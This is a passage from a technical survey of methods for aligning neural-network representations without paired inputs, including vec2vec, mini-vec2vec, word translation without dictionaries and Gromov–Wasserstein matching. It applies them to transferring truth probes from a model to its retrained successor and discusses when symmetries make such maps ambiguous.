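Finding no such feature is weak evidence, because the concept may be spread over several features or lie in the part of the activations that the dictionary doesn't cover. Even for small five-layer networks, the crosscoders in Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati (2026), *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models*, explained only about 87% of the variance. Frozen and refitted probes avoid this problem because they use the whole activation, and if labels are available, they also take much less computation than training a crosscoder.

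A feature that appears in only one network also needs a direct test. Among the features specific to the chat version of Gemma, Minder and colleagues found one that fires when the user states something false. Chat-tuning may have taught the network to recognise falsehood. Alternatively, the base version may already separate true statements from false ones, and the chat version may only have learned to react when a user makes a false one. A truth probe trained on the base version's activations, with the same statements and no chat template, would help decide between these explanations.

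## Mapping between networks without matched inputs

The maps and crosscoders described so far learn from texts that both networks have processed. If only the old model's stored activations survive, without the model or the texts, the tester has two sets of vectors and must work out which parts correspond. Methods for this come from research on translating words between languages and on text-search models, where they work surprisingly well. There appears to be no published test of them on the internal activations of language models, or on one model before and after fine-tuning.

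### Translating words without a dictionary

A word embedding gives each word one vector, which a small model learns from the words that tend to appear near it. Words with similar uses end up close together, and the layout is similar across languages, so the Italian words for "cat" and "dog" are about as close together as the English ones. *Word Translation Without Parallel Data* (Conneau, Lample and colleagues, 2017) used this similarity to translate words without a dictionary. It took 300-entry embeddings of the 200,000 most frequent words in each language, trained separately on each language's Wikipedia, and looked for a matrix W that maps one language's vectors onto the other's.

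Their method starts with an adversary, a second network that receives a vector and estimates the probability P that it is a mapped source word Wx and not a real target word y. The adversary learns to minimise

−(average of log P(Wx)) − (average of log(1 − P(y)))

while W learns to minimise the same expression with the labels swapped, so W improves when the adversary confuses the two. Once the adversary can only guess, the mapped cloud looks like the target cloud. After each step, a small correction pulls W back toward an orthogonal matrix, which preserves the distances between source words.

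This gives only a rough fit, partly because rare words have unreliable embeddings. To refine it, Conneau and colleagues kept the pairs of frequent words in which each word is the other's nearest neighbour after mapping. They treated these pairs as a dictionary and fitted W again with orthogonal Procrustes. Repeating the process usually added less than one percentage point.

Nearest neighbours can mislead in spaces with many dimensions, because some vectors, called hubs, are the nearest neighbour of a great many others. Conneau and colleagues therefore replaced the plain cosine with

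CSLS(Wx, y) = 2 cos(Wx, y) − r(Wx) − r(y)

where r is a vector's average cosine with its ten nearest neighbours in the other language. A hub has a high r, so it loses its advantage.

They tested the result on 1,500 words per language pair. The table gives the percentage of words whose top candidate was a correct translation. The supervised method fits Procrustes on a dictionary of 5,000 source words.

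| Method | English to Spanish | English to French | English to Russian | English to Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversary only, plain cosine | 69.8 | 70.4 | 29.1 | 18.5 |
| Adversary only, CSLS | 75.7 | 77.8 | 37.2 | 23.4 |
| Adversary, refinement and CSLS | 81.7 | 82.3 | 44.0 | 32.5 |
| Supervised, CSLS | 81.4 | 81.1 | 51.7 | 42.7 |

Without a dictionary, the method matched the supervised one for Spanish and French but scored 8 to 10 points lower for Russian and Chinese. The absolute scores depend on the test dictionaries, which Conneau and colleagues compiled automatically. Denisová and Rychlý (2024), in *A Survey of Neural-Network-Based Methods Utilising Comparable Data for Finding Translation Equivalents*, report that two supervised English–Korean methods scored 49% and 52% on an automatically compiled dictionary but 29% and 28% on one compiled by lexicographers. The scores hardly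 changed when the embeddings were trained on web text instead of Wikipedia.

One of Conneau and colleagues' additional experiments resembles a retraining check. They aligned pairs of English word embeddings, so each word's correct match was known. The method aligned the two sets perfectly when they differed only in random seed, and it also worked well when different algorithms had produced them from the same text. It worked less well when one set was trained on Wikipedia and the other on news articles, especially for rarer words.

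### How vec2vec builds a shared space

Most words in one language's word list have a counterpart in the other language's list. Two separate collections of sentences, however, may have no sentences in common.

Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, addressed this harder problem with a method called vec2vec. They worked with text embeddings, each a single vector that a specialised model computes for a whole passage so that a search engine can find passages with similar meanings. They were concerned that someone who steals a database of embeddings, but not the model that produced them, might translate them into the space of a known model and find out what the documents were about.

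An embedding x from model 1 passes through three small networks. An input adapter A₁ takes it into a shared space, a common network T processes it there, and an output adapter B₂ turns the result into an embedding for model 2. Model 2 has its own input adapter A₂, and model 1 its own output adapter B₁. This gives a translation in each direction and a path from each model back to itself:

- F₁ = B₂∘T∘A₁ translates from model 1 to model 2, and F₂ = B₁∘T∘A₂ translates back.
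- R₁ = B₁∘T∘A₁ takes an embedding from model 1 into the shared space and returns it to model 1, and R₂ = B₂∘T∘A₂ does the same for model 2.

Training combines several losses. In the formulas below, x is an embedding from model 1, y is an embedding of some other text from model 2, and E is the average over a set of texts.

The adversarial loss makes translations look like real embeddings. In model 2's space, it has the form

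E log D(y) + E log(1 − D(F₁(x)))

where D is the adversary's estimate that a vector is real. The adversary tries to increase this expression and the translator tries to reduce it. A second adversary does the same job in model 1's space, and two more work in the shared space, where they push the vectors from both models to look alike. These losses compare only whole clouds, so a translator that gave every text the embedding of some other text could still satisfy them.

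The reconstruction loss keeps the shared space from discarding information:

E‖R₁(x) − x‖² + E‖R₂(y) − y‖²

The round-trip loss, usually called cycle consistency, requires a translated embedding to return to where it started:

E‖F₂(F₁(x)) − x‖² + E‖F₁(F₂(y)) − y‖²

The cycle-consistency loss prevents the translator from merging different texts into one vector. It doesn't prevent swaps, because if the forward map F₁ swaps the vectors of two texts and the return map F₂ swaps them back, the loss is zero.

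The distance-preserving loss deals with most such swaps by keeping similar texts similar. For model 1 it averages

(xᵢ·xⱼ − F₁(xᵢ)·F₁(xⱼ))²

over pairs of texts i and j, with a matching term for model 2. The formula that Jha and colleagues print instead compares xᵢ·xⱼ with the product of two translated embeddings from the other batch. Those would be unrelated texts, and minimising the difference would push all products toward one average, so the version given here is probably what they meant. A swap that leaves all distances unchanged still costs nothing, and the next section deals with that problem.

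### How well the translations match

Jha and colleagues trained each translator on two disjoint sets of one million passages from Natural Questions, a collection of search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The main tests used five embedding models built on three pretrained language models: GTE, E5 and Stella on BERT, GTR on T5, and Granite on RoBERTa. For each test passage, the translator had to produce a vector whose nearest neighbour among 8,192 real embeddings belonged to the same passage.

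On held-out passages from the same collection, the translators' top-1 accuracy was between 0.82 and 1.00 for all 20 combinations of source and target. Guessing would succeed about once in 8,000 attempts. On tweets, their accuracy was at least 0.80 in 19 of the 20 combinations, although each tweet had only 800 candidates.

Medical records were much harder, with top-1 accuracy ranging from 0.01 to 0.60 for models with different backbones. Results also fell when one of the models was CLIP, which learned from captioned images. Translation into CLIP's space reached 0.35 at best, and translation out of it ranged from 0.00 to 0.72. A much larger embedding model built on Qwen did better, with 0.92 in one direction and 0.88 in the other, but the test used only 1,024 candidates and training took 20 days on one GPU.

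Training is also fragile. When Jha and colleagues removed the distance-preserving loss, the round-trip loss or the adversaries in the shared space from the GTE-to-GTR translator, top-1 accuracy fell from 0.91 to 0.00. It also fell to 0.00 when they kept every component but didn't tune the training settings. However, judging by their count of trained models, they appear to have done only one full run of each test. Many runs fail even with every component in place, so one failed run is weak evidence that the missing component was essential. In a separate test with a fixed training budget, 14 of 15 random starts reached a top-1 accuracy of 0.80 for two models with the same backbone, but only 3 of 15 did for two unrelated models.

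The number of embeddings matters too. Jha and colleagues reduced the GTE set while keeping one million GTR embeddings.

| GTE embeddings | Top-1 accuracy | Average rank of the right passage, out of 8,192 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1,462 |
| 50,000 | 0.81 | 3.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.85 | 4.5 |
| 500,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.92 | 2.7 |

This arrangement resembles a persistence check in which the tester has a limited set of activations from the old network but can generate as many as they want from the new one. A few thousand stored activations would probably be too few for this method.

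### High similarity without a match

Jha and colleagues compared vec2vec with two baselines. The first uses no map and treats an embedding from model 1 as if it came from model 2. The second, optimal transport, searches for the best overall assignment between two sets of vectors. To make this easier, they gave it embeddings of the same passages from both models, but not the correct pairings. Each cell in the table gives the average cosine similarity with the correct embedding, then the top-1 accuracy.

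| Source and target | vec2vec | No map | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTE to GTR | 0.75, 0.91 | 0.04, 0.00 | 0.70, 0.00 |
| Granite to GTE | 0.87, 0.95 | 0.01, 0.00 | 0.85, 0.00 |
| CLIP to GTE | 0.75, 0.00 | not possible, different widths | 0.85, 0.00 |
| GTE to E5 | 0.87, 0.99 | 0.68, 1.00 | 0.84, 1.00 |
| Stella to E5 | 0.86, 1.00 | 0.38, 0.99 | 0.83, 1.00 |

Mapping CLIP embeddings to GTE embeddings with optimal transport gave a cosine similarity of 0.85, but the correct passage had an average rank of 4,026, close to the 4,096 or so expected from a random ordering.

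This can happen because the embeddings of one model often share a large component. Suppose that all embeddings have length 1 and that the cosine between two random texts averages 0.72. Their average vector then has length √0.72, or about 0.85, which is also its average cosine with the individual texts. A map that sent every text to this vector would score 0.85 but carry no information about any of the texts. The translations in the transport baseline are weighted averages of target embeddings, so they approach this vector when the weights are spread over many texts.

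Conversely, the linear method described below picks out the right text at least 96% of the time, although its translations have cosines of only 0.49 to 0.71 with the correct embeddings after it subtracts the average vector. A tester who reports a cosine should compute it after subtracting the averages and report the constant map's score alongside it. Top-1 accuracy is more informative, but measuring it requires some paired texts, even if the map was fitted without them.

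### Why the comparison starts with no map at all

In the last two rows of the table, the embeddings from GTE, E5 and Stella are so compatible that the no-map baseline finds the right passage in 99% to 100% of cases. This is probably because all three models started from the same pretrained BERT weights, and their later training did not move the coordinates far enough to confuse one passage with another.

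On medical records, using no map was at least as good as using the learned one in all six combinations of these three models. From GTE to E5, for example, top-1 accuracy was 0.98 without a map and 0.54 with vec2vec.

A fine-tuned model is even closer to its original than these three are to each other, so the baseline for any learned map should be the identity map, which leaves every activation unchanged. If vec2vec matches 99% of texts between a model and its fine-tuned version, the tester can't tell how much the map helped without knowing how many texts match with no map. For a concept, the identity baseline is the frozen probe. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) tested this baseline on real activations. It took safety probes from four base models and applied them, with their rescaling constants unchanged, to successors trained by distillation,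 meaning on the output of another model. The probes still worked, although the direction that best separated the classes had rotated.

A probe can fail on the retrained model even when top-1 accuracy is perfect, with or without a map. Hundreds of vector entries together identify a text, while a linear probe reads a single direction. If retraining erased only the truth direction, nearly every text would still match its counterpart. Top-1 accuracy therefore tests the map as a whole, and the tester has to check the concept separately.

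### The linear alternative

vec2vec's networks can bend and fold the space, but they may not need to. Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, matched the same embedding models with a single matrix and no adversary. The method looks for landmarks that both spaces should contain even if they share no texts, such as clusters of passages on the same theme:

1. Subtract the average from each model's embeddings and scale them all to length 1.
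2. Divide each model's embeddings into 20 clusters and compute the cosines between the cluster centres within each model.
3. Match the clusters of one model to those of the other so that the two tables of cosines agree as well as possible.
4. Describe every embedding by its cosines with the matched centres, which now serve as anchors. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times and join the results into one long description, so that a few bad matchings do little damage.
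5. For each source embedding, average the 50 target embeddings with the most similar descriptions, and fit orthogonal Procrustes to these artificial pairs.
6. Map a sample of 10,000 source embeddings, average the 50 nearest target embeddings for each, fit Procrustes again, and average the new matrix with the previous one. Repeat this 50 to 100 times.
7. Cluster the source embeddings into 500 groups, use the mapped centres as starting points for clustering the target embeddings, and fit once more.

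Step 3 is where a correspondence first appears. In an invented example, the old network has clusters for sport, cooking and law. Their cosines are 0.5 for sport and cooking, 0.3 for cooking and law, and 0.1 for sport and law. The new network has clusters X, Y and Z with cosines of 0.5 for Y and Z, 0.3 for X and Z, and 0.1 for X and Y. Y appears in the highest and the lowest of the new cosines, as sport does in the old ones, so Y is sport. Z must then be cooking and X must be law. Formally, the method chooses the matching π that maximises

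Σ Sᵢⱼ S′π(i)π(j)

where S and S′ are the two tables of cosines. Counting each pair once, the matching above scores 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.35. Matching sport, cooking and law to X, Y and Z in that order scores 0.23. With 20 clusters there are far too many matchings to try them all, so the algorithm starts from a random one, improves it by swapping clusters, and keeps the best result of 30 attempts.

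The averaging in steps 5 and 6 makes up for the missing pairs. No target text is an exact counterpart of the source text, but the average of 50 similar ones lies near where the counterpart would be.

Dar used 60,000 passages from Natural Questions, set aside 8,192 for testing, and split the rest evenly between the two models, about 26,000 each. Top-1 accuracy ranged from 0.96 to 1.00 over the same 20 combinations. It was 0.96 for E5 to GTR, vec2vec's weakest case at 0.82, and also 0.96 for Stella to GTR, where vec2vec had reached 1.00. Three repetitions of each experiment gave nearly identical results. A run takes less than ten minutes on a CPU, compared with one to seven days on a GPU for vec2vec. The only failures Dar observed were between GTE and GTR, where some runs stopped at a top-1 accuracy of about 0.90. Using 30 clusters instead of 20 made these failures rarer.

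Besides requiring less computation, the linear method produces a final matrix that is close to a rotation. This helps in a persistence check because, as with paired inputs, a concept that survives a near-rotation is better evidence of correspondence than one that survives a flexible map.

### From text embeddings to internal activations

The methods above rely on distances, so they suit text embeddings, which are trained to make distance reflect similarity of meaning. Next-token prediction does not directly require this of a residual stream. Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026), in *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, observe that recent unpaired methods mostly cover text encoders whose training places embeddings on a sphere, and call it an open problem whether the advances extend beyond such encoders. Their own method, which measures distances in the data instead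 of in the embeddings, aligned image models and models of single-cell biology.

The closest test on internal activations comes from image classifiers. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and Liu (2026), in *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching*, trained pairs of identical networks independently and looked for a rotation R between their activations. They scaled all activations to length 1 and maximised the average of

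exp(−θᵢⱼ² / 2σ²)

where θᵢⱼ is the angle between the i-th rotated activation from one network and the j-th activation from the other. The score is high when the dense regions of the two clouds overlap, and σ sets how close two activations must be to count. They started the search from 50 random rotations and kept the one with the highest score. To test it, they fed the rotated activations from the first network into the later layers of the second and measured how often the combined network classified images correctly.

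| Image collection | Rotation fitted with pairs | Rotation fitted without pairs |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.8% | 96.6% |
| CIFAR-10 (10 kinds of object) | 73.5% | 72.8% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 kinds of object) | 34.5% | 31.2% |

This is a stronger test than measuring similarity, because the receiving network had to use the result. But a classifier's activations tend to form one cluster per class, and aligning ten clusters may be enough to classify most images correctly. Finer concepts could still be mapped incorrectly. Both networks also appear to have processed the same 1,024 images, with only the pairing of activations unknown to the method, which is easier than working with two separate collections of images. Narayanaswamy and colleagues report that the method often still needed some known pairs for more complex spaces, such as CLIP's.

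*Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) fitted rotations between representations of different people's brain activity without using paired examples. The rotations ranked the correct image first in 78% of cases on average. Fitting one rotation per person into a common space, so that all the pairwise maps had to agree, raised this to 82%. Someone with stored activations from several versions of a model could apply the same constraint by requiring the map from version 1 to version 3 to equal the map from 1 to 2 followed by the map from 2 to 3.

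*Optimal Transportation and Alignment Between Gaussian Measures* (2025) addresses a case closer to retraining. It describes how to compare a large language model's representations with those of distilled models, treating them as unpaired distributions. This produces a similarity score, but no map for transferring a probe between models.

### Carrying a probe without pairs

Suppose that the old model is gone, but the developer still has a large set of its activations and a truth probe. The developer could proceed as follows:

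1. Write new labelled statements, run them through the new network, and score them with the old probe unchanged.
2. Run text of the same kind as the lost texts through the new network, and record activations at the layer and token position of the stored ones.
3. Fit a map from the new activations to the stored ones, without pairs or labels.
4. Map the activations of the labelled statements back with it and score them with the old probe.

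The tester can measure the AUROC in step 4 without the old model, because the labelled statements never have to pass through it. If the AUROC is well above the result of step 1 and stays there when the tester repeats the fit from different random starts, the map has probably recovered some of the old coordinate system. If the runs disagree, the tester has to choose between them without using the labels. Conneau and colleagues faced the same problem and chose by the average cosine between the 10,000 most frequent words and their supposed translations. This average rose and fell with the true accuracy.

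Step 2 requires knowing what the lost texts were like. Jha and colleagues, like Dar, drew the passages for both networks from one collection, so they didn't test what happens when the old activations come from, say, customer conversations and the new ones from Wikipedia. Conneau and colleagues had trouble with different sources, which suggests that such a mismatch would make the mapping worse. Even a few surviving prompts would help, because they provide real pairs of old and new activations. Narayanaswamy and colleagues used such pairs to start the search and gave them extra weight in the score.

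How to transfer a probe depends on the form of the map. The rules that Sadeghi and Becker used for probes and steering directions assume an affine map. They work with mini-vec2vec's matrix, but mini-vec2vec first subtracts the average and scales each activation to length 1. A probe fitted on raw activations may depend on their length, so refitting it on the old activations after the same scaling is safer, if their labels are still available. vec2vec's map F is not a single matrix. The tester can still map each activation and score the result, but a steering direction δ becomes F(h + δ) − F(h), which varies with the activation h.

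If the labels are still available but the probe is not, the tester can map the stored activations of true and false statements into the new network's space, train a probe on them there, and test it on the new network's own activations. It also helps to read the new texts whose activations are closest to the mapped examples. If the texts closest to the "true" examples are mostly about geography, the map has preserved the topic of the statements rather than whether they are true.

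A failed transfer is weak evidence that the second model lacks a concept, because the map can lose information that both models carry. In one test of vec2vec, Jha and colleagues embedded descriptions of diseases with the target model and checked whether any of the ten nearest to a medical record was correct. At least one was correct for every record embedded with GTE and for 76% of those embedded with Granite, but for only 36% of those translated from Granite to GTE.

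### Comparing round trips

Some readers of the vec2vec paper have suggested using round trips to find concepts that one network has and the other lacks. The tester can map an old activation x to the new network's space and back, which gives F₂(F₁(x)), or only to the shared space and back, which gives R₁(x). If the truth probe works on R₁(x) but fails on F₂(F₁(x)), the information was lost in going through the new network's space, perhaps because that network doesn't represent it. An advantage of this method is that it needs no list of concepts, since the tester could look for any direction that is preserved in R₁(x) but not in F₂(F₁(x)).

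The round-trip loss undermines this test because it rewards the translator for preserving everything, including concepts the new network lacks. Suppose the new network does not distinguish true statements from false ones. F₁ could still add 0.01 to some entry whenever a statement is true, and F₂ could multiply that entry's deviation by 100 on the way back. The truth probe would then work perfectly after the round trip, and the adversary could hardly detect such a small change. Training without the round-trip loss isn't a promising fix, since Jha and colleagues' translator failed without it.

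A round trip through a pure rotation is uninformative, because rotating an activation and then rotating it back always returns the original. A flexible map can give a poor round trip, but this can also mean that the map works badly on that kind of text. The one-way test avoids hidden information because it starts from activations that the new network produced, which cannot contain information hidden by the translator. Round trips may still help the tester list candidates to check with labelled statements.

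### Cues other than meaning

Another objection is that the successful matches may not depend on meaning. An embedding also encodes other properties of a text, such as how often particular tokens occur in it, and a method could find many of the matches from these alone. The critic who raised this suggested training embedding models on different languages and testing whether the method still matches metaphorical sentences, which have little in common except their meaning. Conneau and colleagues' word translation partly answers the objection, since English and Russian words look nothing alike. But word frequencies and the contexts in which words appear are similar across languages, and the method used frequency directly to select which words to learn from.

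How much this matters depends on how flexible the map is. A rotation moves all directions together, so one fitted to word frequencies can also align meaning, even though meaning played no part in the fit. A more flexible map can align the frequencies correctly and scramble everything else. In either case, matching texts successfully does not show that a particular concept was mapped correctly.

The tester can keep such cues out of the final score by choosing labelled statements so that each word appears equally often in true and false ones. For example, "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Warsaw is in Poland" are true, while "Tokyo is in Poland" and "Warsaw is in Japan" are false. A score that only adds up contributions from individual words cannot separate the true statements from the false ones.

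## When a map fitted without pairs is the correct one

The unpaired methods in the previous section use the distances between activations within each network and how often each kind of activation occurs. A map can agree with both and still match activations that come from different inputs. This happens when the data have a symmetry, a rearrangement that leaves all distances and frequencies unchanged.

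### A flipped map that fits perfectly

Let A be the correct map, which sends each old activation to the new network's activation for the same input, and suppose that it preserves distances. Let S be a symmetry of the old activations. The map A∘S, which applies S first and then A, has every property that an unpaired method can look for:

- It preserves distances, because S and A both do.
- It reproduces the new cloud, because S turns the old cloud into itself and A turns that cloud into the new one.
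- It makes a perfect round trip, because the return map S⁻¹∘A⁻¹ undoes both steps and brings every activation back to its starting point.

But A∘S sends the activation h to the partner of S(h), not the partner of h. vec2vec's losses reward these three properties, so they cannot distinguish A from A∘S.

Suppose both networks store truth as a single number, with true statements in a narrow cluster around +1 and false ones in an equally narrow cluster around −1. The correct map leaves every number unchanged, and the wrong map flips its sign. If half the statements are true, the wrong map also puts half of them near +1 and half near −1. It keeps the clusters 2 apart, and applying it twice restores every activation. A truth probe transferred with this map ranks every false statement above every true one, so its AUROC is 0.

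If 70% of the statements are true, the flipped map puts only 30% of them at +1. The new network puts 70% there, so comparing the frequencies now rules out the flipped map.

Weights of 0.52 and 0.48 also rule out the wrong map in principle, but the tester has only samples. Suppose the tester draws n independent statements from each network and matches the larger cluster in one sample to the larger cluster in the other. The match is wrong if exactly one of the samples contains more false statements than true ones. This happens in a sample when its share of true statements, which has a standard error of about 0.5/√n, falls more than 0.02 below the expected 0.52. With 2,400 statements from each network, the standard error is 0.0102, so each sample has about a 2.5% chance of containing more false statements than true ones, and the tester picks the wrong map about 5% of the time. With 100 statements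 from each, the tester would be wrong about 45% of the time. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, about 20 statements from each would be enough to keep the error rate near 5%.

More data helps only if both samples come from the same mix of texts. If 52% of the old activations came from true statements and 48% of the new ones did, the flipped map fits better, and a larger sample makes the tester more confident in the wrong map.

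Real activations vary in many ways at once, which often breaks a symmetry that would exist if they varied only with truth. In the invented table below, exactly half the statements are true, but true statements mention a capital city more often than false ones.

| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions a capital | 35% | 25% |
| Does not | 15% | 25% |

A map that flips truth alone or both properties would put 25% of the statements where the new network has 35%. No flip fits, although the frequency of truth alone could not rule any of them out.

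### What a closed loop of maps can miss

A tester with several versions of a model can check that the map from version 1 to version 3 equals the map from 1 to 2 followed by the map from 2 to 3. This extends the round trip to three networks, and maps that are wrong by a symmetry can pass it too. In the example on the line, the check fails if one or all three of the maps are flipped. If exactly two are flipped, the flips cancel and the check passes, even though one version is reversed relative to the other two. Passing the check therefore does not show that the maps are correct, although failing it does reveal a mistake.

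### The condition for a unique map

Syrota and colleagues worked out when distances and frequencies determine the correct map. Two networks that process the same kind of data are like two coordinate systems for one landscape, such as latitude and longitude and a national grid. Suppose someone has lost the rule for converting between the systems but knows, in each one, the distance along the ground between every two places and how many people live at each place. They can recover the rule unless the landscape can be rotated or reflected onto itself with every distance and population unchanged.

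The formal version rests on two assumptions:

1. The inputs lie close to a smooth surface M, which has fewer dimensions than the raw data. M is bounded and in one piece, and the inputs cover all of it with a smooth, positive density. Any noise is small enough that each input has a single nearest point on M, the one it came from.
2. Each network provides coordinates for M. A smooth one-to-one function f turns the old network's activations into points of M, another function f′ does the same for the new network's activations, and both have smooth inverses.

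The correct map is then A = f′⁻¹∘f, which turns an old activation into a point of M and that point into a new activation. The distance between two old activations h₁ and h₂ is

d(h₁, h₂) = d_M(f(h₁), f(h₂))

where d_M is the length of the shortest path along M. The new network's distances use f′ in the same way. Mathematicians call this pulling the distance back from the data. It matters because ordinary distances between activations depend on how a network happens to scale its coordinates. If one network stores the brightness of three pictures as 1, 2 and 3, and another stores it as 1, 4 and 9, the gaps are equal in the first network and unequal in the second. Measuring how much the picture itself changes gives the same answer in both.

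A symmetry S is now a one-to-one map from M to itself that preserves d_M and the distribution of the data. Syrota and colleagues prove that the maps between the two networks that preserve distances and frequencies are exactly those of the form f′⁻¹∘S∘f. So A is the only such map if and only if the data's only symmetry is the identity, which leaves every point in place.

In the core of the proof, T is any map that preserves distances and frequencies. The composition f′∘T∘f⁻¹ converts a point of M to an old activation, applies T, and converts the result back to a point of M. This rearranges M without changing distances or frequencies, so it is a symmetry S, and therefore T = f′⁻¹∘S∘f. Conversely, substituting any symmetry S into this formula gives a map that preserves both.

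The second assumption is strong for a persistence check. If retraining erased the difference between two inputs, the new network gives both the same activation, so f′ does not exist and no one-to-one map is correct. An unpaired method would still return a map. The theorem therefore cannot establish that a concept survived. It assumes that both networks kept every distinction in the data, and it gives the condition under which their activations can be matched without pairs.

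### Why exact symmetry is rare and near-symmetry is not

Syrota and colleagues also prove that symmetry is the exception. On any surface, an arbitrarily small change to the data density can remove every symmetry, and if the density has no symmetry, a small enough change cannot create one. In their example, data cover a sphere evenly, so every rotation and reflection is a symmetry. Adding a bump, a region where data are more common, leaves only the rotations about the axis through the bump and the reflections that keep it in place. A second, smaller bump off that axis leaves a single reflection, and a third bump off the mirror plane removes that reflection too.

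A test of this used 2,000 points for each of two copies of the sphere, one rotated by 60 degrees. With three bumps, a matching method that used no pairs recovered the rotation to within 5 degrees. With one bump or none, the error stayed large no matter how many points the method used for matching.

The proof covers exact symmetry but not near-symmetry. Weights of 0.52 and 0.48 break the flip just as weights of 0.7 and 0.3 do, but detecting the imbalance takes more than a hundred times as many samples. Real data often have such near-symmetries, and the wrong map they allow fits almost as well as the correct one.

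Some training methods make the correct map harder to identify without pairs. Contrastive losses, which many text-embedding models use, pull the embeddings of related inputs together and push all others apart. This tends to spread embeddings evenly over a sphere, while other losses push them toward a round Gaussian cloud. Rotating or reflecting either shape leaves it unchanged. So if two models reached these ideal shapes, an unpaired method that measures distances between the embeddings could not distinguish the correct map from the same map followed by an arbitrary rotation. Actual embedding models evidently stay far enough from the ideal for unpaired methods to work, because vec2vec and mini-vec2vec found the right passages. For example, mini-vec2vec matches clusters of passages that lie at unequal distances from one another, and a perfectly even spread would remove this unevenness.

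The problem also disappears if both networks processed the same inputs and only the order was lost. Even when points are drawn at random from an evenly covered sphere, the sample is irregular, because no two pairs of points are exactly the same distance apart. If all distances are the same in both networks, only one ordering makes their distance tables match, and Syrota and colleagues prove that three or more points are enough for this. A tester who has lost the pairing but kept the set of texts is therefore much better off than one who has to use different texts. For the same reason, a test on the same inputs in shuffled order, like the one Narayanaswamy and colleagues appear to have run, cannot show how well a method handles symmetry when the inputs differ.

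### Gromov–Wasserstein matching

Gromov–Wasserstein matching puts the search for a distance-preserving map into a formula. It looks for a coupling η, a table in which ηᵢⱼ is the weight that the method assigns to matching old activation i with new activation j. The rows and columns have to add up to the observed frequencies. The best coupling minimises

Σ (dᵢₖ − d′ⱼₗ)² ηᵢⱼ ηₖₗ

where dᵢₖ is the distance between old activations i and k, and d′ⱼₗ is the distance between new activations j and l. The cost is zero only if every matched pair of distances agrees. Under the assumptions above, and with the whole distribution instead of a sample, the couplings with zero cost are exactly those that come from distance- and frequency-preserving maps. If the data have no symmetry, there is only one.

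Finding it is difficult because the cost is not convex, so a search that moves only downhill can stop at a solution that is not the best. In the example on the line, let t be the weight that the coupling moves from "true" to "false", which must equal the weight it moves back. The cost is then 16t(1 − 2t), which is 0 for the correct matching, rises to 2 at t = 0.25, and then falls again.

| True statements | Correct matching | Top of the hill | Flipped as far as the weights allow |
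|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 52% | 0 | 2 | 0.31 |
| 70% | 0 | 2 | 1.92 |

A search that starts beyond t = 0.25 ends in the last column, even with 70% true statements. Solvers usually start by spreading each activation's weight over all the others in proportion to their frequency. With 52% true statements, this gives t = 0.2496, almost exactly at the top of the hill, so small sampling errors can send the search in the wrong direction.

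Syrota and colleagues therefore start from a convex problem, which has no such hills. For each activation, they record the distribution of its distances to all the others. With 70% true statements, a true statement has 70% of the data at distance 0 and 30% at distance 2, while a false one has the reverse. Turning one profile into the other means moving 40% of the data a distance of 2, so the penalty for matching a true statement with a false one is 0.4 × 2² = 1.6. Because the method can compute all such penalties before it begins matching, the total penalty rises linearly with t, and the search always ends at the correct matching. With 52% true statements the penalty for a mismatch is only 0.16, and with 50% it is 0, so the convex problem cannot resolve a symmetry either.

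Distance profiles are also less precise than the full set of distances. Syrota and colleagues construct a dataset on a torus, the surface of a ring, that has no symmetry even though almost every point shares its profile with another. They therefore use the convex problem only as a starting point. They minimise a weighted sum of the two costs in four stages, setting the weight on the profiles to 1, 0.8, 0.5 and then 0, and start each stage from the previous solution. On the sphere with three bumps, Gromov–Wasserstein matching alone ended more than 90 degrees off in 4 to 8 of 10 runs, at every number of matched points up to 256. The staged version had no such failures with eight or more points.

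The coupling usually matches regions correctly but mismatches many individual activations. The last step therefore fits a rotation to the coupling and trains a small neural network to correct the rotation. The training penalizes changes in distances and round trips that don't return an activation to its starting point. Syrota and colleagues call the whole procedure Neural Gromov–Monge Alignment.

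### How much the choice of distance matters

Syrota and colleagues trained autoencoders on pictures using two different priors, which are assumptions about how the compressed vectors should be spread out. For each dataset in the table, they fitted the map on 3,000 pictures per network, with no overlap between the sets. The score is top-1 accuracy among 10,000 test pictures.

| Pictures and networks | New method, no pairs | Best other method without pairs or labels | Rotation fitted on true pairs |
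|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, both with a Gaussian prior | 0.967 | 0.941 | 0.955 |
| Digits, different priors | 0.955 | 0.571 | 0.512 |
| Clothing, both with a Gaussian prior | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.782 |
| Clothing, different priors | 0.871 | 0.065 | 0.071 |

With different priors, even a rotation fitted on the correct pairs matched only 7% of the clothing pictures, because the two networks are not rotations of each other. Ordinary distances between the same clothing pictures correlated at about 0.61 across the two networks, while distances pulled back from the pictures correlated at above 0.97. A persistence check based on ordinary distances can therefore fail even when both networks contain the same information and the data have no symmetry.

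### Faces matched to their mirror images

Photographs of faces have a near-symmetry, because flipping them all from left to right preserves the distance between any two, and a face is about as common as its mirror image. Syrota and colleagues aligned seven pairs of networks trained on celebrity photographs, using five different samples for each pair. Of these 35 runs, 7 failed. With Gromov–Wasserstein matching alone, 10 failed, so the convex start fixed three runs and caused no new failures.

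To find out what went wrong, they flipped every test photograph, ran the flipped versions through both networks, and checked whether the maps sent each face to its own mirror image. In every failed run, the maps found the mirror image with accuracy between 0.87 and 0.99 and the true partner with accuracy of at most 0.11. In the successful runs, accuracy at finding the true partner was at least 0.947. The closest flipped photograph to a face was its own mirror image only 10% to 12% of the time, so the networks had not simply confused faces with their reflections.

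The quality of the fit did not distinguish failed runs from successful ones. With Gromov–Wasserstein matching alone, the cost was between 0.0103 and 0.0108 in failed runs and between 0.0104 and 0.0106 in successful ones. Narayanaswamy and colleagues found that high scores went with good alignments in their experiments, and they suggest restarting until the score is high. This works only when the wrong solutions fit badly. They themselves expect geometry to be more useful when there is less symmetry.

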